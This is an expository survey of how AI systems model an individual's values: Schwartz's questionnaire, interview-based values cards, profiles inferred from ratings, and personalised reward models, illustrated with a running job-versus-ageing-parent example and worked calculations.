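# Modelling a Person's Values for AI: How They Are Elicited, Encoded and Carried from One Model to the Next

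## What it means to model a person's values

A value model is an account of what one person cares about that an AI system can consult when it advises or acts for that person. Researchers build value models because many questions people ask AI systems have no answer that is right for everyone. For example, a woman might ask an assistant whether to accept a better-paid job in a city several hours by plane from her ageing father, who lives alone. The assistant can look up salaries, rents and the price of home care, but these facts do not settle the decision. Someone who puts duty to family above most things has good reason to stay, while someone who has worked towards this kind of post for fifteen years has good reason to go.

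Requests like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and a classifier marked roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, as requests for guidance on what the users should do in their own lives. Career questions made up 26% of the requests. It is less certain how often such requests involve a real conflict of values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) ran a classifier over 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. It found only 92 requests for personal advice, and at least two important values conflicted in 23 of them, or 25%. With so few cases, the 95% interval is 17% to 35%, and the count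 misses conflicts that surface later in a conversation.

The same paper includes an example very similar to the job-and-parent case. A user has been offered a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but also coordinates medicine deliveries for older neighbours and does the late bottle feeds for a sister's newborn twins. On the questionnaire, this user scored high on achievement and self-direction and near average on caring for others. A language model recommended staying at home, both when unmodified and when given the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Every version that worked from the user's values recommended the residency. The researchers had instructed the model to take a clear side, and they picked the example to illustrate their method, so we can conclude from it that a value profile can reverse a piece of advice, but not how often that happens.

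### Values, preferences and personas

A value here is something a person considers important across many situations, such as honesty, security or achievement. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging. Values are broader than norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation. The refined version of his theory arranges 19 values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and values further apart tend to conflict. The circle has four regions: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The choice in the job-and-parent case is hard because achievement belongs to self-enhancement, while caring for people close to her belongs to self-transcendence. The theory doesn't rank any of the 19 values as better than the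 others, but people differ in how they prioritise them.

A preference is narrower than a value. It is a person's ranking of particular options in a particular situation. The woman may prefer the new job to staying put. That ranking depends on her values and on the facts, and it would probably change if her father fell ill or her brother moved in next door. Her values can't be inferred from the ranking alone, since she might take the job out of ambition or because the salary would pay for a carer.

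Value models take many forms, from a paragraph of prose to a mathematical function. A value profile is a value model written as text or as a short list of scores on named values.

"Persona" is harder to define. Language model researchers use the word often and vaguely, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature into work on role-playing, where a researcher assigns the model a persona, and work on personalisation, where the system adapts to its user's persona. In the job-and-parent case, the user's persona would be a description of the woman, and the model's persona would be the character that answers her. Both affect the advice. An assistant with a cautious character may tell everyone to stay, however much information it has about them.

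One system can involve both senses. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) gives the example of a philosophy tutor that speaks as Socrates while building a picture of its student from their conversations. The terms are clearest if "persona" means a character, real or invented, whose way of thinking and speaking a language model can reproduce, and "value model" means a record of what the user cares about. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds that a persona need not behave identically everywhere. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the same values and traits, together with the situation, predict both styles.

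### Eliciting, encoding and using values

Building and applying a value model takes three steps. The first, elicitation, is getting information about the person's values from questions, choices, conversation or records. The second, encoding, is putting that information into a form a machine can use. In the third, the system uses the information to adjust its recommendations or actions.

These steps are older than language models. Engineers who built decision support systems, programs that recommend options to a user, worked on the same problem and called it preference elicitation. Such a program needs an accurate picture of the user's preferences, including unstated ones, without asking about what earlier answers already imply. One formulation treats the preferences as a hidden state. Each answer gives partial evidence about that state, and at every turn the program either asks another question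 or makes its recommendation. Online catalogues became a large market for this research, with rated products as the options. A general assistant faces questions that nobody listed in advance, which is the main reason some researchers have turned from preferences to values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that values carry over to new situations, unlike records of particular past choices.

Their own system shows the steps at work. To elicit values, they use a questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar each one is to them. To encode the answers, they average the ratings that belong to each of Schwartz's 19 values and re-centre the results on the respondent's own mean. This gives a score *u* for each value, positive for what the person ranks above their own average and negative for what they rank below it. When a question arrives, a language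 model labels how relevant each value is to it, with a score *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two:

*s* = *u* × *r*

The two values with the highest *s* then guide the reply.

Suppose the woman scores 1.2 on achievement, 0.6 on self-direction and 0.1 on caring, and the relevance labels are 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its label gives 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so achievement and self-direction will guide the advice towards the job. If she scored 1.5 on caring, it would rank above achievement, and the model would have to weigh the two against each other, much as she does.

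Each step can fail separately. She may rate herself as the daughter she would like to be. A profile of nineteen numbers cannot record a promise she once made to her mother. And a language model can receive a good profile and still give the same advice as before. Researchers also define success differently. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want the advice to reflect the user's priorities and do not try to predict what the user would decide. Other researchers judge a model by how well it predicts that decision.

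### What a value model is for

Personal advice is the most familiar purpose. The person reads the advice and can reject it, so a mistaken profile does limited damage as long as she notices the mistake.

A second purpose is to guide agents, AI systems that take actions for someone. *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (Sosebee, 2026) discusses a proposal by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind for a "personal advocate" that negotiates, compares and monitors on its user's behalf, and develops over time a model of the user's preferences, circumstances and values. Such an agent might settle the terms of the woman's contract, trading salary against days of remote work, before she has seen the draft. It would need to know how much she values a weekend with her father, and she would learn of any errors only after the terms were settled. Krier says the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned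 to its user and producing evidence that it is.

The remaining purpose concerns many people at once. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) argues that developers should train AI on the differences between people's values instead of treating those differences as noise. He distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so the woman would read the case for going and the case for staying. A steerable model answers from a stated perspective, such as that of someone who puts family first. A distributional model gives answers that, over many runs, match the spread of opinion in some population. Steerable pluralism is closest to modelling one person. Distributional pluralism requires data on many people but not an accurate model of any one of them.

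### Why standard training gives everyone the same adviser

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust these weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in books, articles, code and forum posts. The result is a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that good prediction requires some model of the people in the text. In their example, Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job, and a plausible next sentence has to take his aim into account. A base model can therefore continue a story about a daughter who leaves or one who stays.

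Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. Marks and colleagues interpret this as refining one persona, the Assistant, out of the many available after pretraining, though they are unsure how fully this explains AI behaviour.

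The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the developer's instructions and the earlier turns. The model uses it to compute activations, temporary numbers that pass from layer to layer to produce the next word. A value profile can be added as text in the prompt, as a steering vector added to the activations, or as a change to the weights, often through a small add-on called an adapter.

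Much post-training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers pool the comparisons to train a reward model, a function *r*(*x*, *y*) that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the odds that a rater prefers one response to the gap between the two scores. The language model, now called the policy and written π, then learns to produce responses that score well, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the model π₀ it started as:

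maximise E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Nothing in this expression represents the person asking or the person who did the rating.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that tells the woman to stay and 40% prefer the reply that tells her to go. The fitted gap in reward is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If the starting model gave each reply half the time and β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the expression tells her to stay about 98% of the time. Everyone who sends the same words therefore gets nearly uniform advice, although only a modest majority of raters preferred it. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. Sorensen objects that both methods maximise averaged preferences and do not explicitly account for how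 preferences vary.

A single policy is unobjectionable for questions of fact, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept. It can also treat users differently, because it responds to the prompt, and a user who explains what matters to her may get different advice from one who does not. Pooled training determines both the model's default for a user who doesn't state her values and how far the model will move from that default when she does.

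### Five views and four questions

Proposals for closing this gap differ on where to find a person's values. One is to ask the woman what matters to her and write down her answers in a form she can read and correct. Researchers who distrust self-description would infer her values from her past choices. A more ambitious approach is to build a digital twin, a value model meant to reproduce her answers and decisions as a whole. Others would focus on the assistant's own character, so that shared values such as honesty and care make it a good adviser even to people it knows little about. Sceptics doubt that she has a fixed set of values to capture. Sorensen, who favours modelling individuals, accepts that a person's values are neither fully specified nor static.

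Four questions divide these views:

- How closely do a value model's judgements match those of the person it represents? This is its fidelity.
- Does a value profile work best in the prompt, the activations or the weights?
- How much fidelity remains when developers replace the underlying model, which is the value model's portability, or change the way they train it?
- Who may read, correct or overrule a value model, and what should limit its use?

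## The case for asking people and writing the answers down

The most direct way to learn what people value is to ask them, and the easiest record for them to check is a written one. The woman considering the distant job could read in her value profile that she puts achievement well above caring for her family. If that statement is wrong, ten years out of date, or true only at work, she could correct it herself. If the same information were stored in the weights of a reward model, she would see only the advice and have to guess what the model had got wrong about her.

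Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, loosely relate this kind of editing to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The profile puts into words a principle that her past judgements suggest, and she decides whether she endorses it. She may learn from it that her choices have favoured her career for years, and could then accept the description or decide to change. The same paper argues that values are a fairer basis for describing people than demographics, because people can choose at least some of their values but not the country they are born in.

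*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) makes the related argument that if a model works from values stated in words, an auditor can trace unwanted behaviour to a particular value and the context where the model applied it. Both arguments depend on the words meaning the same thing to the person who reads them and the model that acts on them.

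### Nineteen values and 57 portraits

The best-tested way of asking is a questionnaire built on Schwartz's theory. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives values from three human requirements: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the welfare and survival of groups. Because every society faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in every culture to recognise the values. He arranges them in a circle in which neighbouring values blend into one another, so researchers can divide it as finely as they need. He first divided it into ten values, and moved to 19 after research showed that people reliably distinguish about that many.

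| Place on the circle | Values and their aims |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Dependability (being someone one's own group can rely on); caring (the welfare of that group's members); tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself); concern (equality, justice and protection for all); nature (preserving the environment) |
| Border with conservation | Humility (recognising one's own insignificance in the larger scheme) |
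| Conservation | Interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); conformity to rules; tradition; societal security; personal security |
| Border with self-enhancement | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power over people; power over resources; achievement (success by social standards) |
| Border with openness to change | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty and challenge); self-direction of action; self-direction of thought |

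The current version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is a single sentence, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. The six possible answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and only two of them express dissimilarity. People tend to think it looks good to hold values, so most answers fall on the similar side, where the scale needs finer steps. Most people finish in four to eight minutes.

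Researchers then centre each value's score on the respondent's own average, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do:

centred score = average of the value's 3 ratings − average of all 57 ratings

Suppose the woman and her brother both fill in the questionnaire. She tends to choose high numbers and averages 5.0 over all the items, while he averages 4.0.

| Value | Her ratings | Her average | Her centred score | His ratings | His average | His centred score |
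|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | +1.00 |
| Achievement | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +0.67 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Power over resources | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

By the plain averages, the two care equally about their family, and she values wealth more than he does. Centring removes the effect of her generally high ratings. After centring, caring for family is well above his other values but in the middle of hers, and wealth ranks equally low for both.

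Centring a person's scores never changes the order of her values, but it can change the advice she gets. Suppose Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system labels a question with relevance 0.5 for achievement and 1 for power over resources. With her plain averages, score times relevance is 2.83 for achievement and 4.00 for power over resources, so power over resources would guide the reply even though she ranks it low. With centred scores, the products are 0.33 and −1.00, so achievement would guide it.

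Schwartz recommends centring because, he argues, values affect behaviour through trade-offs, so researchers should measure their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reply that a person's average rating can carry meaning too. Someone who rates every value low may not be guided much by values, and centring makes her look the same as someone with strong convictions and the same ranking. An adviser that sees only the centred scores would appeal too strongly to values she holds weakly.

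*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested how well three items measure each value, using answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The test was Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who rate one item high also rate the others high. The average across the 19 values was 0.70, and 15 of them passed the threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Achievement averaged 0.60 and passed in only 27 groups, and humility passed in only four. Two of the achievement items concern ambition and success, while the third concerns recognition by other people, so someone who wants to do fine work and someone who wants applause can end up with similar scores. This is a problem for the job-and-parent case, where achievement is one of the two values in conflict. The four broad regions of the circle passed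 a stricter threshold of 0.70 in every group, so a coarser profile would be more reliable.

Interpreting a person's scores also requires knowing the typical ones. Across the 49 groups, the median for caring was 0.79 above the respondents' own averages, the highest of all the values, while the median for achievement was 0.08 and for power over people −1.40. The woman's 0.00 on caring equals her own average, so a system that uses only her own ranking will miss that it is low compared with most people's scores.

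More recent work supports the questionnaire. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the Chinese version measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. Vecchione and Davidov (2026), in *Can the PVQ21 Measure Schwartz's Refined Values?*, gave 645 Italian adults both the full questionnaire and a 21-item version, and concluded that single items from the short version capture most of the 19 values. Using the short version would cut the time to two to five minutes, but with one item per value, researchers can't check whether a respondent answers consistently about the same value.

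All of these versions deliberately leave out the situation. Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities at work or with family may vary around her general ones, and researchers can reword the instructions to measure her priorities in those settings. The profile still won't record what she thinks caring for her father consists of.

### Interviews that start from a choice

Klingefjord and colleagues, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, think words such as "freedom" and "honesty" are too vague to guide a model. They take their definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimacy. Both are criteria, but only intimacy reflects what she cherishes.

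Their interview is designed to find criteria like intimacy. Participants choose one of three messages that someone might send to an AI assistant. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The remaining message asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Participants say what the assistant should consider in its answer, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 takes the conversation from there:

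1. It usually begins by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they have mentioned.
2. If they reply with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
3. If they are stuck, it can ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it and what that person would notice.
4. It checks that the things they list matter to them in their own right and are more than means to an end.
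5. It writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and the list of things to attend to, which the participant edits until satisfied.

The woman might begin by saying "family comes first". Asked what she notices when she acts on that, she might mention the moments when her father needs help and won't ask for it, and the routines that let him feel he still runs his own house. Cheap flights would come off the list, because she wants them only as a way to visit. With the resulting card, an assistant could ask whether a brother or a neighbour would notice those moments if she left. An assistant that knew only that she scored high on caring would not know to ask this.

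Cards also distinguish between people who use the same word for different values. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called "honesty": one about matching claims to the evidence, one about preventing misunderstanding, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. An assistant that tries to be honest in all three ways at once could easily annoy the people who hold any one of these values.

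In the study, 97% of participants arrived at a card, including people who started from a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The researchers used a language model to grade how ideological each opening message was, and the grade did not correlate with how far people later agreed that their values expressed what they cared about. Participants who started with slogans did not, on the whole, feel that the interview had talked them out of their convictions.

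### The moral graph

A card describes one person. To combine cards from many people, Klingefjord and colleagues build a "moral graph", a network in which each card is a point and each arrow leads from one value to another that participants judged wiser in a given context. A new value is wiser for someone than an old one if, once she has learned to choose by the new value, she no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else.

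Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to the other. Each participant reads three of these stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, which counts indirect judgements as well as direct ones. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

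The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process. Their answers produced a graph of 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the last. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value's position between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, and 89% called the position fair.

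On abortion, the graph also gave a high rank to a value held by people with direct experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants stated most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Nobody had named these participants as experts beforehand. The result covers only one value on one question, and the study did not test whether the same happens elsewhere.

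Participants may have agreed partly because of the stories. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the method and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half of the participants the same story with the change reversed would help measure the effect.

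Participants also saw cards written for the scenarios they had not chosen. They marked these as wise for their own scenario 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for cards written for it. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. It might equally mean that many cards are agreeable enough for anyone to approve, in which case an assistant would learn little from them about a particular person.

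For modelling one person, the card is more useful than the graph. Suppose most participants agreed that a wiser daughter would weigh her father's needs against her own. The woman might find that worth considering, but their agreement isn't evidence of what she values now. The interview would also need a small change, because it asked people what a chatbot should consider when answering a stranger, and hers should ask about her own life.

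### Profiles written from past judgements

Interviews and questionnaires take time, and many people have already given ratings and comparisons. A language model can read these and write down the values they seem to reflect. The person still gets a text to read and correct, but doesn't have to write the first draft.

Inverse Constitutional AI works this way. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, a language model uses the list to compare possible replies, and those comparisons train the assistant. Findeis and colleagues (2024) instead start with existing comparisons and recover written principles that would account for them. If someone consistently picked the blunter of two replies, the recovered principle might be "prefer directness to tact", and she could say whether that was her reason or whether she picked the blunt replies because they happened to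 be shorter.

Sorensen and colleagues apply a similar idea to individuals and measure how much information the text preserves. An encoder, a language model given suitable instructions, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a value profile. A decoder, a smaller language model, reads the profile and a new question and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half, using ratings that the encoder had not seen. They did not train the encoder. Training both parts together might have produced a private code that looked like English but meant something else.

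To compare profiles with other descriptions of a person, they measure how much each one improves the decoder's predictions. They train one decoder with no information about the person and another with a description *g*. For every new rating they record the loss, which is −log of the probability the decoder gave to the answer the person actually chose. The loss is small when the decoder was confident and right. The usable information in *g* is the drop in average loss:

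information in *g* = average loss without *g* − average loss with *g*

Suppose each question has two possible answers and, without information about the person, the decoder can do no better than a coin toss. Its average loss is then 1 bit. If the person's past ratings lower the loss to 0.80 bits, the ratings contain 0.20 bits of usable information. If a profile written from the same ratings lowers the loss to 0.85 bits, the profile contains 0.15 bits, or 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

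The ratings came from six datasets, and the researchers rely mainly on the four large ones, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information in each of the four. That percentage is a share of the improvement the examples bring, so where the examples help only a little, the profile helps even less. In the moral judgement dataset, the "people" are written values, rights and duties that the researchers treated as raters. The result there shows that an encoder can recover a value that was already in words, which is easier than describing a human being.

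Profiles also beat demographic descriptions on four of the five datasets that included demographic data. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinion, where party politics explains a great deal and the demographic descriptions included political affiliation. Giving the decoder both generally worked best. Using a profile alone therefore gives up some accuracy. That may be justified, since a person may not want an assistant to infer her opinions from her age and religion.

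A further experiment suggests that some of these profiles are less individual than they look. The researchers picked a handful of profiles and assigned each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. For toxic language and political opinion, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as giving everyone their own. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information for toxic language and 51% for political opinion. Shared profiles kept much less for hate speech and moral judgements. For the first two topics, then, a personal profile mostly identifies which group someone belongs to. That is enough to predict how they will rate an offensive joke, but the woman's decision probably depends on details that no group shares.

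### Does changing the words change the prediction?

The case for written values depends on legibility, meaning that a reader who changes the text can foresee what the model will do differently. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues gave the decoder the same question with 100 different profiles and chose the two that produced the most different predictions. They then showed an observer both profiles and both predictions and asked the observer to match them, which guessing would get right half the time.

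One question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. One profile expressed a strong belief in individual liberty, and the other put the collective good above individual needs. As most readers would expect, the prediction for the liberty profile gave 92% to "moral" and the prediction for the other gave 94% to "immoral". Across the six datasets, the observer matched predictions to profiles correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, so the predictions follow the plain meaning of the profiles.

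However, the observer was Gemini, and the same family of models had written the profiles, so they may be clearer to it than to a person. The researchers also chose the pairs with the largest differences, which are probably the easiest to match. The lowest score, 80%, was for choices between chatbot replies, the task closest to giving advice.

More importantly, the test compared whole profiles with each other, whereas a person who corrects her profile changes only one line. Suppose the woman adds, "I would not move away while my father lives alone." She would expect the advice about this job to change, the advice about her pension to stay the same, and the new line to take precedence over any older line about ambition that conflicts with it. The matching test checks none of these expectations. Sorensen and colleagues list conflicting information within a profile as a question for future work,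 and they also call for studies of how well people feel their profiles represent them. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could let people edit single sentences, ask them to predict which answers will change, and count how often their predictions are right.

### People who cannot say what they value

One objection to asking people about their values is that they don't know the answer, or know it only as a phrase they have picked up. Supporters of asking concede much of this. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people usually answer questions about values with goals, norms, rules or slogans. Schwartz's first questionnaire asked respondents to rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", and Schwartz and Cieciuch report that it worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling.

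Schwartz replies that people can recognise values they have never put into words. In the later questionnaires, respondents therefore read a description of a person and say how much they resemble that person, without seeing the word "values". People compare themselves with others every day, and they can do so without a theory of their own motives. The values interview relies on a similar ability, since interviewees describe a memory or a person they admire before they state a principle. A profile drawn from past ratings requires even less, because the person only has to read a draft and correct it.

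The reply works against the claim that people have nothing to report, but it is weaker against the worry that they will approve of a description because it is pleasing. Most people would like to be someone who never lets her family down, and after listening for 15 minutes a chatbot can write a card that almost anyone would be glad to endorse. It would be useful to test whether participants shown a stranger's card alongside their own can tell which is theirs. People's answers may also change from one occasion to the next, as sceptics about fixed values stress.

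Even a stable and honest answer can fail to predict what someone does. The woman may sincerely say that the portrait of a devoted daughter describes her and still take the job. She might then say that the portrait was wrong, or that it was right and she fell short of it, and her adviser cannot tell which from the text alone.

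## The case for inferring values from choices

A woman who calls herself a devoted daughter and then takes a job far away has given her adviser conflicting evidence about her values. Researchers who infer values from choices would put more trust in the decision, because it required her to give something up and describing herself did not. The economist Paul Samuelson developed a theory along these lines in 1948, under the name revealed preference. Choosing is also easier than explaining. Someone who reads two replies can often tell which she prefers, even if she couldn't have described the difference beforehand.

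A reward model fitted to a person's choices is also practical, because developers can use it to train a language model directly or to pick the best of several generated replies. With a written profile, a person or a model still has to work out what the words imply for each new reply.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) compared people's written instructions with their choices as evidence of which replies they prefer. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies. The participants also wrote instructions for how an assistant should behave. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised replies 61.9% of the time. Replies fitted to five of a participant's choices won 76.7% of the time, and replies fitted to ten won 80.2%. However, language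 models playing the participants supplied many of the choices and also judged the replies, which may have favoured the method based on choices.

In most of this research, the data don't match the argument. The argument is that decisions are sincere because people have to give something up to make them, but nearly all the recorded choices are between two pieces of text on a screen. A person who picks the reply that says "stay with your father" gives up no more than one who ticks "very much like me" on a questionnaire.

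### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is again the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If options A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, 90%. Researchers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

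Suppose reply A tells the woman to take the job and reply B tells her to stay. Half of the raters put career first and pick A 90% of the time, while the other half put family first and pick B 90% of the time. Fitted separately, the first group has a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of A, and the second has the same gap in favour of B. If developers pool the choices, A wins half of the comparisons and the gap is zero, as it would be if every rater had tossed a coin. Training a language model on the pooled scores doesn't move it towards either reply, so it keeps its initial leaning.

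The data can be used to tell these two situations apart unless the raters' names have been removed. If each person answers two similar questions, raters with firm views give the same answer both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), while coin-tossers do so in 50%. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that the only extra requirement of their method over standard training is several comparisons known to come from the same person.

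They also showed pooling fail on a real language model. They built a dataset with two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful reply and one who always prefers the more honest one, and kept only the pairs of replies on which the two disagree. A pooled reward model based on GPT-2 predicted the choices with 49.8% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

### Reward models with a part for each person

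Variational preference learning, the method that Poddar and colleagues propose, is an early way of giving a reward model a personal part. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder reads a few of the person's past comparisons, including which reply she chose in each, and produces a probability distribution over a short vector *z*, which stands for whatever is distinctive about her preferences.
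3. The reward model scores a new reply using both the text and *z*, so the same reply can score differently for different people.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[log P(her choices | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | her comparisons) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the encoder for moving a person's distribution *q* away from a common starting distribution *p*, so the encoder should move *q* only when her comparisons justify it. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 74.8% on the pairs where the helpful and honest users disagree, and from 53.5% to 61.5% with four simulated users.

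In 2025 several groups moved to a simpler design. They assume that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to a small number of shared considerations. The system learns *K* base functions φ, each of which scores replies in its own way, and represents a person by *K* weights:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = w₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + w₂φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + w_Kφ_K(*x*, *y*)

Suppose one base function rewards advice that advances a career and another rewards advice that keeps a family together. "Take the job" scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and "stay" scores 0 and 3. If the woman's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 1.4 for "take the job" and 0.9 for "stay". The gap of 0.5 means she would pick "take the job" 62% of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.8 and 1.8, and she would pick it 27% of the time.

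*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes this design from recommender systems, which use other customers' ratings to fill in a customer's missing ones. For a new person, the system keeps the base functions fixed and fits only her weights, which are few enough to estimate from a few choices. In LoRe the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so someone who dislikes what one base function rewards can be described only if another rewards the opposite. PReF, a version of the design by Shenfeld and colleagues, allows negative weights.

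The base functions are learned from earlier users' choices, so they can only express ways in which those users differed. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the functions their system learned from one simulated dataset. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resemble the traits given to the simulated users. A system with these functions could learn that the woman likes short, friendly replies, but not how she weighs her father against her career. It might learn that if developers collected choices between replies that take different sides on such questions. Even then, she would find her weights harder to check than a written profile drawn from ratings.

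### How many choices a new person must supply

Researchers usually measure these models by accuracy on new pairs, which is the share of pairs where the model scores the person's chosen reply higher. Guessing gives 50%. The gain over a pooled model on the same test is more useful than accuracy alone, because some tests are much easier than others.

| Test | People | Choices from each person | Pooled model | Personalised model |
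|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, helpful or honest replies | 2 simulated users | 2 to 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Bose and colleagues, replies to varied prompts | 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Bose and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 20 paid annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

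In the last three rows, the people tested had supplied no data for the base functions. The PRISM result stands out because a gain of ten points from about four choices would make personalisation practical for almost any assistant.

A later paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), reran the earlier methods on PRISM and did not reproduce LoRe's advantage. For new participants, LoRe reached 59.7%, slightly below the pooled model's 60.2%. The paper's own method, VRF, reached 61.6%, 1.4 points above the pooled model. The two studies used different random splits of participants. They also trained their models differently, as Bose and colleagues worked from the fixed outputs of an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained a small language model throughout. Still, the pooled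 models scored nearly the same in both studies, so a difference in test difficulty doesn't explain why LoRe's advantage disappeared.

Results for variational preference learning vary even more. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it on simulated users with fixed tastes in style, and it scored 78% after five answers and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%. (The paper describes these figures as a measure of how well the model ranks replies in the text, but as win rates in the caption.) In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), variational preference learning scored 50.2% on the helpful-or-honest test, where Poddar and colleagues had reported 74.8%. The base models were different, and the encoder may be fragile. Lee and colleagues note that the encoder can collapse when feedback is sparse, so that everyone gets much the same *z* and the model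 is in effect pooled again.

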